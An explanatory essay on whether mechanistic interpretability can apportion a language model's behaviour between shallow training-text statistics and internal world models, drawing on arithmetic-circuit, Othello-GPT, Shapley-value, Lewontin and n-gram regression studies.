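# Whether interpretability can measure how much of a large language model's behaviour comes from shallow statistics and how much from internal models

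## The dispute and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the string "226 - 68 =", a good one will print the correct answer, 158. The answer alone does not show how the network arrived at it, because several quite different methods could produce the same number.

The network could have recalled the answer. Web text is full of worked sums, and there are only about 500,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000 whose results are not negative. A network with billions of adjustable numbers might store many of them. It could also have combined rough rules. Suppose one rule favours answers between 150 and 180 for inputs of about this size, another favours answers ending in 8 because the inputs end in 6 and 8, and a third favours answers from 140 to 165. No single rule performs subtraction, but 158 is the only number that satisfies all three.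 Or the network could have carried out a procedure, such as the column subtraction that children learn. It would borrow a ten to take 8 from 16, borrow a hundred to take 6 from 11, and write down 1, 5 and 8.

The example comes from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which looked for the mechanism inside four models. The same puzzle arises for nearly everything language models do, and the debate over it uses several terms that need defining. Shallow statistics are regularities in the training text that a model can use without representing what the text is about, such as how common a word is and which words tend to follow it. Memorisation means reproducing specific stored text or facts from training. A heuristic is a simple local rule that is right often enough to help but covers only some inputs, and a bag of heuristics is a large set of such rules whose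 outputs add up to an answer without any general procedure. An internal model, or world model, is a representation of the state of some domain (the position on a game board, the streets of a city) that the network computes and then uses to produce its output.

Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a network. Researchers have not settled whether it can measure how much of a model's behaviour comes from shallow statistics and how much from internal models.

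### How a transformer turns text into an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Llama3-8B, a Meta model and one of the four that Nikankin and colleagues studied, has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000. For that model, "226 - 68 =" is four tokens and the answer is one, so whatever method it uses, it has to finish the subtraction in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

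The model acquires its abilities in pretraining. A training program feeds it stretches of text, has it predict each next token, and compares the prediction with the token that actually came next. At the start, the predictions are no better than chance. After each error, the program adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computations, so that the same error would be smaller next time. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, which is further, narrower training, for instance on good answers to users' questions or on a single kind of task. A mechanism found in a network after fine-tuning on sums may come from the fine-tuning. Nikankin and colleagues wanted to see what ordinary training produces, so they did no fine-tuning on arithmetic.

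The weights are fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each input. A stored fact has to be in the weights, whereas a representation of the specific subtraction problem or game position in a given input can exist only in the activations.

Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in a form that suits interpretability. The network first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it.

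Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons do this work. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, at the equals sign, a head can copy in information about the "226" three places earlier. GPT-3 has 9,216 attention heads. MLP neurons operate on one token's stream at a time. A neuron becomes active when the stream contains a certain pattern, and it then adds its own fixed list of numbers to the stream, in proportion to how active it is.

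After the last layer, the network converts the total at the final token into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Because the residual stream is a sum, components' direct contributions to a logit add up, apart from a rescaling step. Suppose each of the three rough rules for 226 - 68 adds 2 to the logit of every answer it favours. Then 158, which satisfies all three rules, gets 6, and 168, which satisfies only two, gets 4. Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so 158 is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as 168. Without the rule that favours answers from 140 to 165, the two would be equally probable.

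### Predicting from counts

The most deflationary account of a language model needs none of this machinery. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next one from how often each run occurs in a body of text:

$$P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1}) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(w_1 \dots w_n)}{\mathrm{count}(w_1 \dots w_{n-1})}$$

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates the idea with the phrase "The best pet is a". If the phrase appears 100 times in the text and "dog" follows it 60 times, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6. The approach goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who around 1950 experimented with predicting the next letter of English text from the letters before it.

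Counting becomes unreliable as n grows, because most long runs of words occur once or never in the training text. A model that conditions on all four tokens of "226 - 68 =" has a count to use only if that exact subtraction appeared in its training text. A bigram model (n = 2) predicts the next token from the equals sign alone.

Shallow statistics are certainly part of what a language model computes, and the dispute is about what else it computes. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and converts it straight into logits. Such a model can at best approximate bigram statistics. Every full-size transformer contains the same direct path, which often seems to handle bigrams that no broader rule covers, such as "Obama" following "Barack". With one layer of attention heads and no MLP neurons, the network amounts to a bigram model plus a collection of "skip-trigrams",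 in which an earlier token and the present token jointly raise or lower the score of a possible next token.

### Parrots, world models and bags of heuristics

The sceptical position takes its name from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender and Gebru, 2021). Bender and Gebru wrote that a language model stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They distinguished transformers from n-gram models, which usually draw on five words or fewer, and granted that transformers use far longer stretches of text and can seem coherent for paragraphs. But they argued that human readers supply this coherence.

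They gave two reasons for this. First, they argued that the output cannot rest on any model of the world, because the training data consist of linguistic form alone, without meaning or a listener. Second, they cited experiments in which researchers removed spurious cues from test questions, which showed how much the models had depended on those cues.

The argument from principle is weaker than the experimental one. It depends on inferring what a network computes from what went into its training, and as Beckmann and Queloz object, a training objective is little guide to how a network fulfils it. For instance, a system that has to predict legal moves from game records would benefit from keeping track of the board. The experimental argument applies only to the models and tests in question.

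In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a network to investigate whether language models collect "surface statistics" or represent the process that generates their training sequences. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and reported that it computes the state of the board and uses it to predict legal moves. Other groups reported similar evidence for chess and simple mazes.

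In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules rather than a single orderly procedure. That same year, a group of student researchers conjectured that Othello-GPT works out the state of its board in the same way. Melanie Mitchell had been impressed by the later Othello work, but after these findings she judged in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that there was still no strong evidence for abstract world models in language models.

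The Othello case blurs the opposition between the two camps. The rules that the students found compute the contents of squares, so a bag of heuristics may be how a network builds its internal model. Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT's activations encode the board, but doubts whether the encoding is abstract enough to carry over to, say, a 10-by-10 board. The definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) is less demanding. It requires a representation of the current state of the world that a simple function can extract from the activations, plus some conditions to exclude trivial cases. A network could meet that standard and still be brittle, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a world model.

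### Why the proportions matter

People who disagree about whether shallow statistics or internal models matter more now tend to allow that a language model may use both. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it possible that many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics. Mitchell supposes that humans do something similar. Beckmann and Queloz go furthest and describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from verbatim recall to general procedures. If they are right, a language model does have internal models alongside other mechanisms, but knowing this is little help in predicting what it will do next.

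People mostly want to know how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Stored answers don't help with a question that the training text never contained. Heuristics work on some new questions, but they fail when too few apply or when the wrong ones outweigh the right ones. A correct procedure or an accurate internal model should extend to new cases of the same kind.

Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes a language model that researchers at Harvard and MIT trained to give directions between points in Manhattan. Its directions were nearly perfect, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. A system with a consistent street map could have found a way round the closures. The result shows that a model can do its ordinary task almost perfectly with a very poor map. It does not show how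 much a general-purpose model depends on a patchwork in place of a consistent internal model, because this was a single network trained for one narrow task.

It is also not enough for a good mechanism to be present. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit (a subset of the network's components that carries out a particular task) that processes logical form correctly. Other components respond to whether the content is plausible, and they can override the logical circuit. The model is less ready to accept a valid argument that starts from "All apples are vegetations" than one that starts from "All apples are edible fruits". From an inventory of mechanisms, we would conclude that this model performs logical inference, but we could not tell how it will treat an odd premise, because that depends on the relative strength of the two mechanisms, which an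 inventory leaves out.

People therefore want to measure a share, which is the fraction of some stated quantity, such as accuracy, that one can credit to one kind of mechanism on a stated set of inputs.

### What looking inside adds

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a system uses an internal model or looks up its answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine, now called Blockhead, that passes for intelligent by looking up every response in an enormous table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give a smaller example, a program that perfectly predicts every tic-tac-toe board state from a table of move sequences. It would be unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game.

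Experimenters can partly get around this by choosing inputs for which the candidate mechanisms would produce different outputs. Take "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". After "cabinet", a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will give "is" a higher probability than "are", while a model that tracks the structure of the sentence will do the opposite. Millière reviews many such experiments. In one from 2022, Lee and Schuster tested whether GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, matches reflexive pronouns such as "himself" to the right noun. It almost always did when no other noun came between the two. When one did, its accuracy fell to chance, and its errors suggested that it tended to match the pronoun to the closest noun.

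This kind of test is good, but the experimenter has to think of the rival mechanisms beforehand. It also gives no information about inputs for which those mechanisms predict the same output, and such inputs are probably the great majority in ordinary text.

Interpretability researchers can also use those inputs. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property off the network's activations, or make an intervention, which means changing an activation or a weight and observing how the output changes. For 226 - 68, an intervention should have different effects depending on the mechanism. If the network recalls the answer, erasing the stored item should spoil this answer but not the answer to 227 - 68. If it adds up rough rules, disabling one of them should modestly weaken the answers to many subtractions. If it does column subtraction, some activation must record that a ten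 has been borrowed from the tens column, and erasing that record should change the answer from 158 to 168.

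## What a share of behaviour could mean

Interventions like these could establish which mechanisms a network uses for 226 - 68. To say how much of its subtraction comes from each, a researcher also has to choose which quantity to divide among them. Several quantities are possible, and a mechanism can have a large share of one and a small share of another.

### Quantities to divide

A share could mean the percentage of cases in which a stand-in for the network, such as a bigram model, has the same top prediction as the network. Suppose a network chooses between "is" and "are" by tracking sentence structure, and that in 95 of 100 test sentences the subject and the noun nearest the verb are both singular or both plural. A stand-in that goes by the nearest noun will match the network on 95 sentences, although the network never uses that rule, and a stand-in that tracks structure will match it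 on all 100. The two scores add up to 195%, so they can't be shares of one whole.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes explanations that only produce the same outputs as a network from those whose intermediate steps also match its activations, layer by layer. The nearest-noun rule reproduces the outputs well, but its steps don't match the activations.

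Another candidate is loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a single token it is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 1,024 tokens are equally likely at first, so the loss is 10 bits. Shallow statistics narrow these to four equally likely tokens, and the loss falls to 2 bits. An internal model then identifies the right one, and the loss falls to zero. Shallow statistics have removed 8 of the 10 bits, or 80% of the loss. But guessing among those four tokens would be right only a quarter of the time, so shallow statistics contribute about 25% of the accuracy.

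Variance explained, the fraction of the variation in a measurement that a factor predicts, can mislead too. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about its input, an easy one that depends on a linear feature and a hard one that depends on a highly nonlinear feature. It answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the answers, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard feature only about 5%. Part of the gap arose because the network learned the easy feature first, and the gap narrowed when the experimenters trained it on the hard feature first. Features that are common in the training data also tend to explain more variance. Shallow statistics tend to be simple and common, so their share of the variance in activations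 will probably overstate their role in behaviour.

Another way to measure a mechanism's share is to count the weights it uses. This tends to give memorisation a larger share, because a table of stored answers needs room for every entry while a procedure does not. A compact procedure could produce most of a network's correct answers using a small fraction of its weights. The shares also need not add up to 100%, because the same weights can belong to more than one mechanism. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, one component can perform several operations at once.

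### Two mechanisms and 90 points of accuracy

Perhaps the most direct way to measure a mechanism's share is to ablate it and count how many more answers the network gets wrong. Suppose a network has one mechanism, S, that relies on shallow statistics and another, D, that computes an internal model. The network answers 90% of the test questions correctly with both mechanisms and none correctly without either. These two results don't determine how accurate it would be with only S or only D.

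| Case | S alone | D alone | Both | Cost of removing S | Cost of removing D | Shapley value of S | Shapley value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| The network needs both | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Their effects add | 45 | 45 | 90 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

If either mechanism is enough on its own, removing one doesn't lower accuracy, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. If the network needs both, removing either lowers accuracy by all 90 points, and the two drops add up to 180. The drops sum to the accuracy the researcher wanted to divide only when the mechanisms' effects are additive.

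Shapley values always sum to the right total. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players wins together. One adds the parts in every possible order, notes how much each part raises the score when it arrives, and averages. Writing $v$ for the accuracy with a given set of mechanisms in place, the value for S is

$$\phi_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,v(S) - v(\varnothing)\,] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,v(S,D) - v(D)\,]$$

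If either mechanism is enough on its own, S contributes 90 points when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, which averages to 45. If the network needs both, S contributes nothing when it is added first and 90 points when it is added second, which also averages to 45. S has the same value in both networks, but disabling it would leave the first network's performance unchanged and make the second fail completely.

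The interaction, $v(S,D) - v(S) - v(D) + v(\varnothing)$, distinguishes these cases. It is -90 when either mechanism is enough, +90 when the network needs both, and zero when the effects add. A Shapley value reported without the interaction is an average over situations that may have little in common.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives these three arrangements names from electronics. Two components form an OR gate if either is enough to produce the effect, an AND gate if the effect requires both, and an ADDER gate if their contributions sum. The paper also compares two interventions, noising and denoising. In noising, the experimenter runs the network on a normal input and replaces a component's activation with one from a corrupted input. In denoising, the experimenter runs it on the corrupted input and restores the component's normal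 activation.

Noising finds complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, because an OR gate still works when only one of its inputs is removed. Denoising finds complete OR gates but not complete AND gates, because restoring only one input of an AND gate has no effect. Both methods find ADDER gates. In the S and D example, noising S measures how much is lost by removing it and denoising S measures how much it contributes alone, so its Shapley value is the average of the two.

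Most work on finding circuits uses noising, which matters for faithfulness, the proportion of the full model's performance that remains when only the circuit is left intact. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs only one input to each OR gate, and any input will do. If S and D are the inputs to an OR gate, one team could publish a circuit containing only S and another a circuit containing only D. Both circuits would be 100% faithful, but the teams would draw opposite conclusions about whether the network relies on shallow statistics.

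Testing every combination would answer the question for two components, because there are only four combinations. The number doubles with each additional component, so 20 components have more than a million combinations, and a large language model has thousands of components.

The shares also depend on the choice of test questions. Suppose that either mechanism is enough for common prompts but only D can answer rare ones, and that the full network scores 90% on both kinds. If 80% of the prompts are common, S alone scores 72 points and D alone scores 90. The Shapley values are 36 for S and 54 for D, so S has a share of 40%. If only 20% of the prompts are common, S alone scores 18, the Shapley values are 9 and 81, and the share of S falls to 10%, even though the network is the same. By the removal measure, S contributes nothing on either test, while the contribution of D rises from 18 points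 to 72.

### Why interacting causes resist division

Geneticists argued over much the same problem half a century ago, when some of them wanted to say how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) is the classic reply. Lewontin wrote that if two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. In the same way, a plant's height can't be divided into centimetres due to water and centimetres due to fertiliser.

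The usual way round this is to divide the variation in a population instead of the trait itself:

$$Y - m = (G - m) + (E - m) + GE + e$$

Here $Y$ is an individual's score and $m$ is the population average. $G$ is the average score of everyone with the same genes, $E$ is the average score of everyone in the same environment, $GE$ is the interaction that the sum of these two effects leaves out, and $e$ is random error. Lewontin called the equation's apparent separation of genetic and environmental parts an illusion, because both averages depend on who is in the population.

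One genotype might do better in the cold and another do better in the heat by the same amount. Averaged over the whole range of temperatures, genotype would make no difference. But in a population that lives mostly in the cold, the analysis would show a strong genetic effect and very little interaction. The S and D shares changed with the mix of prompts for a similar reason.

A share of variance is also a poor guide to what an intervention will do. Lewontin showed that holding the environment constant at a temperature where the genotypes differ most can increase the total variation. Even a trait with a heritability of 1.0, meaning that genetic differences account for all of its variation in some population, can change completely after a simple change in the environment. By the same reasoning, a network could get its whole score on one test from shallow statistics and still use an internal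 model on other kinds of questions.

Lewontin thought researchers should study the norm of reaction, which is the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. For a network, this would be a table of its accuracy on each kind of prompt with each set of mechanisms in place. In the S and D example, the table has eight entries. It is more useful than any of the shares because researchers can use it to calculate the shares for any mix of prompts.

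Without such a table, somebody has to choose the mix. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, asks which distribution of genotypes and environments should be the standard one: a uniform distribution, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one history has produced. For a language model, the corresponding choices would be equal numbers of every kind of prompt, the prompts a researcher cares about, or the prompts users actually send. All three are defensible, and they can give quite different shares.

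Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples do not clearly separate effects from the measurable factors behind them, which obscures how hard it is to get from effects to factors. The same caution applies to ablation, because a 30-point drop in accuracy is an effect and does not show what the missing component computed. Northcott, extending Lewontin's critique more than 30 years later, agrees that analysis of variance is a bad measure of the strength of causes, but proposes a better one.

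Lewontin allowed an exception. If the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, their effects add to those of the environment, and the analysis of variance describes how the causes work. Logits nearly meet this condition, since each is approximately the sum of what the components contribute. In the example of 226 - 68, it is legitimate to say that each of the three rough rules supplied a third of the logit for 158.

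The three rules have equal shares of the logit, but this doesn't mean that each supplied a third of the accuracy. Without the rule that favours answers from 150 to 180, 158 ties with 148, so the network would have a 1 in 2 chance of being right if it had to guess among the tied answers. Without the rule that favours answers from 140 to 165, 158 ties with 168 and 178, and the chance would be 1 in 3. Without the rule that favours answers ending in 8, 158 ties with 15 other numbers, and the chance would be 1 in 16.

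Dividing credit between mechanisms is also legitimate when only one of them can answer any given prompt, as when two men lay separate bricks. Suppose S could answer only the common prompts and D only the rare ones. On the test with 80% common prompts, removing each mechanism, restoring it and computing Shapley values would all give S 72 points and D 18. These shares would still apply only to that mix of prompts.

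### Where shallow statistics end

Even with an additive quantity and a fixed set of prompts, a researcher has to decide which mechanisms count as S and which as D. The 2025 definition of a world model by Li and colleagues offers one test. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha$ the process that turns it into the network's input, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns this input into activations. The network contains a world model if there are simple functions $g$ and $\varphi$ such that

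$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

Reading the activations with $g$ gives the same description as inspecting the world directly with $\varphi$. Both functions have to be simple ($g$ might be linear, for example), because a complicated enough $g$ could do the modelling itself.

Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function can read the same description off the input. This can be hard to meet, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of many facts, including which capital belongs to which country. Finding geography in a language model's activations with a probe therefore does not by itself show that the network has done more than pass on what was in the data. A world model is emergent only if no simple function can read it off the output either. This excludes, for example, a representation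 of sentiment in a network whose task is to label the sentiment of a text.

To count as causal, the world model must also affect the output in the way that its content predicts. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that other researchers trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Those researchers found that a single neuron tracked the sentiment of the review. When they fixed it at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. The neuron explains only one aspect of the output, because it does not determine which character comes next. Finally, a world model may be local, meaning that it works only for some subject matter. Li and colleagues suspect that local world models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

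These criteria are useful because researchers can test them, and the condition about learning comes closest to separating shallow statistics from internal models. But the separation depends on which functions the researcher accepts as simple. Accepting more functions makes it easier to find a world model in the activations, and also easier to find the same model in the raw input, in which case it no longer counts as learned. The criteria are also yes-or-no tests. Li and colleagues accept that a network may meet them only approximately, and they treat this as evidence that a world model explains part of the behaviour, but they offer no way to measure how large that part is.

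Length could also be a criterion, since a procedure is shorter than the table it replaces. Column subtraction needs the result for every pair of digits, with and without a borrow, which makes 200 small cases. Applying these column by column is enough to do all of the roughly 500,000 subtractions that a full table would list separately. Beckmann and Queloz regard this kind of compression as a mark of understanding a principle. Their main example is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which the sum starts again from zero at 113. It first memorised its training examples and later replaced them with a compact circuit that also worked on new pairs of numbers.

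Unlike a yes-or-no test, length allows for degrees, so a bag of a few thousand heuristics would fall somewhere between the table and the procedure. But a short mechanism is not necessarily deep. The rule that copies the number of the nearest noun is very short, and it is just what people mean by a shallow heuristic. Length separates storage from computation better than it separates shallow statistics from internal models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who equate structure with compressibility, also caution that a zip file is shorter than the original but does not obviously help anyone understand the contents.

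### Measuring an explanation by its proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) based a measurement on the link between understanding and length. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP neurons, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the integer just below it, then copies what it attends to.

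The researchers then looked for proofs that a model's accuracy is at least a given figure. Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works, but takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that the computation splits into separate paths. Because of how these paths combine, it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers in them. This takes about $2^{25}$ operations, some four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that use the full explanation of the mechanism are shorter still. One takes about $2^{21}$ operations and guarantees at least 70.2%.

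The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume that the parts of the network the explanation leaves out take whichever values would hurt performance most. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for models that the explanation fitted more closely. The result is a curve that relates the length of a proof to the performance it can guarantee. If a network really did store its answers in a table, a good proof would probably have to be nearly as long as a check of every entry.

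The 30 points missing from the 70.2% mostly measure how much the proof could not rule out, not the contribution of another mechanism, so the 70.2% is not the share of the model's accuracy that comes from its procedure. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors in several components can compound, in the worst case, until the proof guarantees almost nothing, even though the actual errors stay small. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. This is a sound use for them, but so far Gross and colleagues' method covers only one-layer models on a toy task, and it does not divide behaviour among mechanisms.

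### Whether there are two kinds of mechanism at all

Some interpretability researchers doubt that there is a boundary between heuristics and internal models. According to the heuristics hypothesis, a network consists entirely of simple local functions, with each layer's functions working on the outputs of earlier layers. On this view, a procedure that looks general is many heuristics applied in sequence. Column subtraction makes this plausible. Each of its 200 cases is a small lookup, and the procedure is general only because a borrow passes from one column to the next. If the hypothesis is right, heuristics produce 100% of every network's behaviour, and the interesting question is how they combine.

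Any computation can be broken down into simple steps if the number of steps is unlimited, so the hypothesis in this form rules nothing out. A computer consists of logic gates that are easy to understand one by one, but this does not make the whole machine understandable. Defenders can reply that they also predict people will be able to understand the heuristics in a real network, and that this prediction could turn out to be false. They could make the hypothesis more precise, for example by limiting how many earlier heuristics each one may depend on. The evidence for the hypothesis is also somewhat weaker than it looks, because researchers can find simple heuristics more easily than complicated data structures.

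Beckmann and Queloz keep the distinction between better and worse mechanisms, but several mechanisms in their "motley mix" can contribute to one answer. They describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One pathway responds to words like "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores (logits) of sports in general, including football. Another responds to Jordan's name and raises "basketball" while lowering the alternatives. Both contribute to the logit of "basketball". One could divide that logit between them, but if the model needed both pathways to answer correctly, there would be no fact about how much of the correct answer came from each.

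Their account of modular addition also makes the contrast between a bag of heuristics and a procedure look less sharp. The network represents numbers as rotations around a circle and adds them by adding the angles, at five different frequencies. At any single frequency, several wrong answers also score highly, and only the right answer scores highly at all five, much as three rough rules together pick out 158. The modular addition circuit differs in that each of its five parts applies to every pair of numbers, while a rule that favours answers from 140 to 165 helps with only some subtractions. If that is the difference that matters, researchers can look for it by checking how widely each part of a mechanism applies, without first deciding whether to call the whole mechanism an algorithm.

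## How well training-text statistics predict a model's outputs

The easiest way to measure the role of shallow statistics is without looking inside the network. A researcher counts words in the training text, builds a predictor from the counts, and checks how closely its predictions match the network's. This method has produced some of the highest figures in the debate, including one of 98%.

### Three simple measures and 98% of the variance

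That figure comes from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025). The researchers examined 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Some were transformers, including the Pythia family, whose checkpoints and training text are public. Others used Mamba or RWKV, designs without a transformer's attention heads.

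The test material was more than 110,000 words in ordinary sentences from the web, none of which appeared in the models' training text. For each word, Michaelov and colleagues took the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it and tried to predict this number from three simple measures: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability (which depends on the four words before it), and how similar it is in meaning to the preceding words. To judge similarity they used fastText, a published set of embeddings in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists of numbers. They combined the measures in a linear regression:

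$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w) \approx b_0 + b_1 \log p_1(w) + b_2 \log p_5(w) + b_3\, s(w)$$

Here $p_1$ is the word's frequency, $p_5$ its 5-gram probability and $s$ its similarity to the context. Regression gives the coefficients $b_0$ to $b_3$ that best fit the data. R², the share of variance explained, measures how well they fit.

The 98% is the best fit for any model at any point in training. Each model's fit peaked early, at between 0.86 and 0.98, when word frequency dominated the model's predictions. A network at that stage has learned little more than that words like "the" are common and words like "cabinet" are rare, so a formula that includes word frequency predicts its outputs very well. The fit then fell sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion weights and fell furthest in the largest ones, but after the first steps of training it never dropped below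 0.5. Michaelov and colleagues observe that models start to do well on standard benchmarks only after the peak. The 98% therefore describes a model that doesn't yet do well on those benchmarks, and the figure for trained models is at least 50%.

In every model, the coefficient on frequency rose first, then fell as the coefficient on 5-gram probability rose, and finally both settled. Larger models shifted further from frequency towards 5-grams. At the end of training, the models still gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts implied.

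Explaining half the variance is also less impressive than it sounds. "The" occurs thousands of times as often as "cabinet", and any competent predictor of English will on average give common words higher probabilities, whatever its mechanism. A formula that captures only this difference can explain much of the variation in log-probabilities without predicting which of two equally common nouns the model will prefer in a given sentence.

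### Choosing the rule afterwards

An earlier study measured agreement on the model's top choice instead. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, worked with rules that look at up to seven preceding tokens. For each token, a rule either keeps it, drops it, or accepts any token in its place. The rule then predicts whatever most often followed the matching runs in the training text. There are 378 distinct rules of this kind. In one children's story, the text "Roxy loved to" matched a rule that required a full stop, then any token, then "loved to". The rule's top prediction was "play", and so was the model's. (The story went on with "climb".)

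For every token in a sample of new text, Nguyen searched the 378 rules for the one whose probabilities came closest to the model's. This closest rule had the same top choice as the model 79% of the time on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and 68% of the time on Wikipedia.

These figures are high partly because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing what the model had predicted. Suppose there are ten rules, and each agrees with the model on a random 20% of tokens, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the ten agrees on a given token is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Nguyen's rules overlap a great deal, so the inflation is smaller than in this example, but still large. He also tested a single rule fixed in advance, which uses the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that occurs in the training text.

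| Text | Fixed rule agrees with model | Best of 378 rules agrees with model | Model agrees with actual text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 56.7% | 78.9% | 69.6% |
| Wikipedia | 43.9% | 67.7% | 54.9% |

Choosing the rule afterwards adds more than 20 points in both cases. The fixed rule is crude, so a better n-gram model might agree with the network more often. But the network has to settle on one of many plausible continuations by itself, and the best-of-378 figure credits that step to the rules. A choice among 378 rules can carry as much information as a choice among 378 words. The agreement would be just as high if an internal model did all the difficult work by selecting the rule.

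Nguyen calls the rules a "descriptive" approximation and not an "explanatory" one, because the method doesn't predict which rule will fit. He also notes that a set with one rule for each word in the vocabulary would trivially match every top choice. His rules do better than that, since their full set of probabilities also came closer to the model's as he let them use more context. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the average distance fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven.

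### Larger models depend less on short runs of words

If shallow statistics matter less in more capable models, larger models' predictions should correlate less with n-gram counts. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found this within the Pythia family. They used 3,085 sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", and at least 100 people had supplied the next word for each. They compared how Pythia models and a 5-gram model built from Wikipedia ranked the possible answers. The rank correlation with the 5-gram model was 0.57 for the Pythia model with 70 million weights and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion.

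This agrees with the regression results, in which the fit fell most for the largest models. The correlation was also lower for models trained on text with duplicate documents removed, and the drop was largest in small models. Some of the correlation in small models therefore seems to come from text repeated many times in their training data. The largest model in either study has 12 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, so any estimate of the correlation at frontier scale would be a guess.

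Correlation with 5-grams would also fall if a network replaced short-range statistics with long-range ones or with a larger set of heuristics, so the fall does not by itself show that the share of internal models is rising.

### Why predicting an output does not explain it

A system that answered geography questions by consulting an accurate map would complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A 5-gram model built from ordinary text would probably also favour "Paris", because most of what people write about the capital of France is true. Over thousands of such prompts, the map-based system's answers would correlate strongly with the n-gram counts, even though it doesn't use them.

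The nearest-noun rule for "is" and "are" likewise matched the outputs of a network that never used it. Because text is about the world, n-gram counts will often agree with anything that predicts text well. If the R² is 0.5, the network could therefore get half, nearly all or hardly any of its predictions from shallow statistics.

Two results from Michaelov and colleagues support this reading. They repeated their regressions with n-gram counts from text the model had not trained on, and the fit barely changed. So the fit mostly reflects general properties of English text rather than what a particular network stored from its training data. They also trained transformer, Mamba and RWKV models on the same text in the same order. After the first 80 steps, the log-probabilities from the three designs correlated at 0.93 or more. These designs process text in quite different ways, so if they give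 nearly the same outputs, we can't learn much from the outputs about how any of them works.

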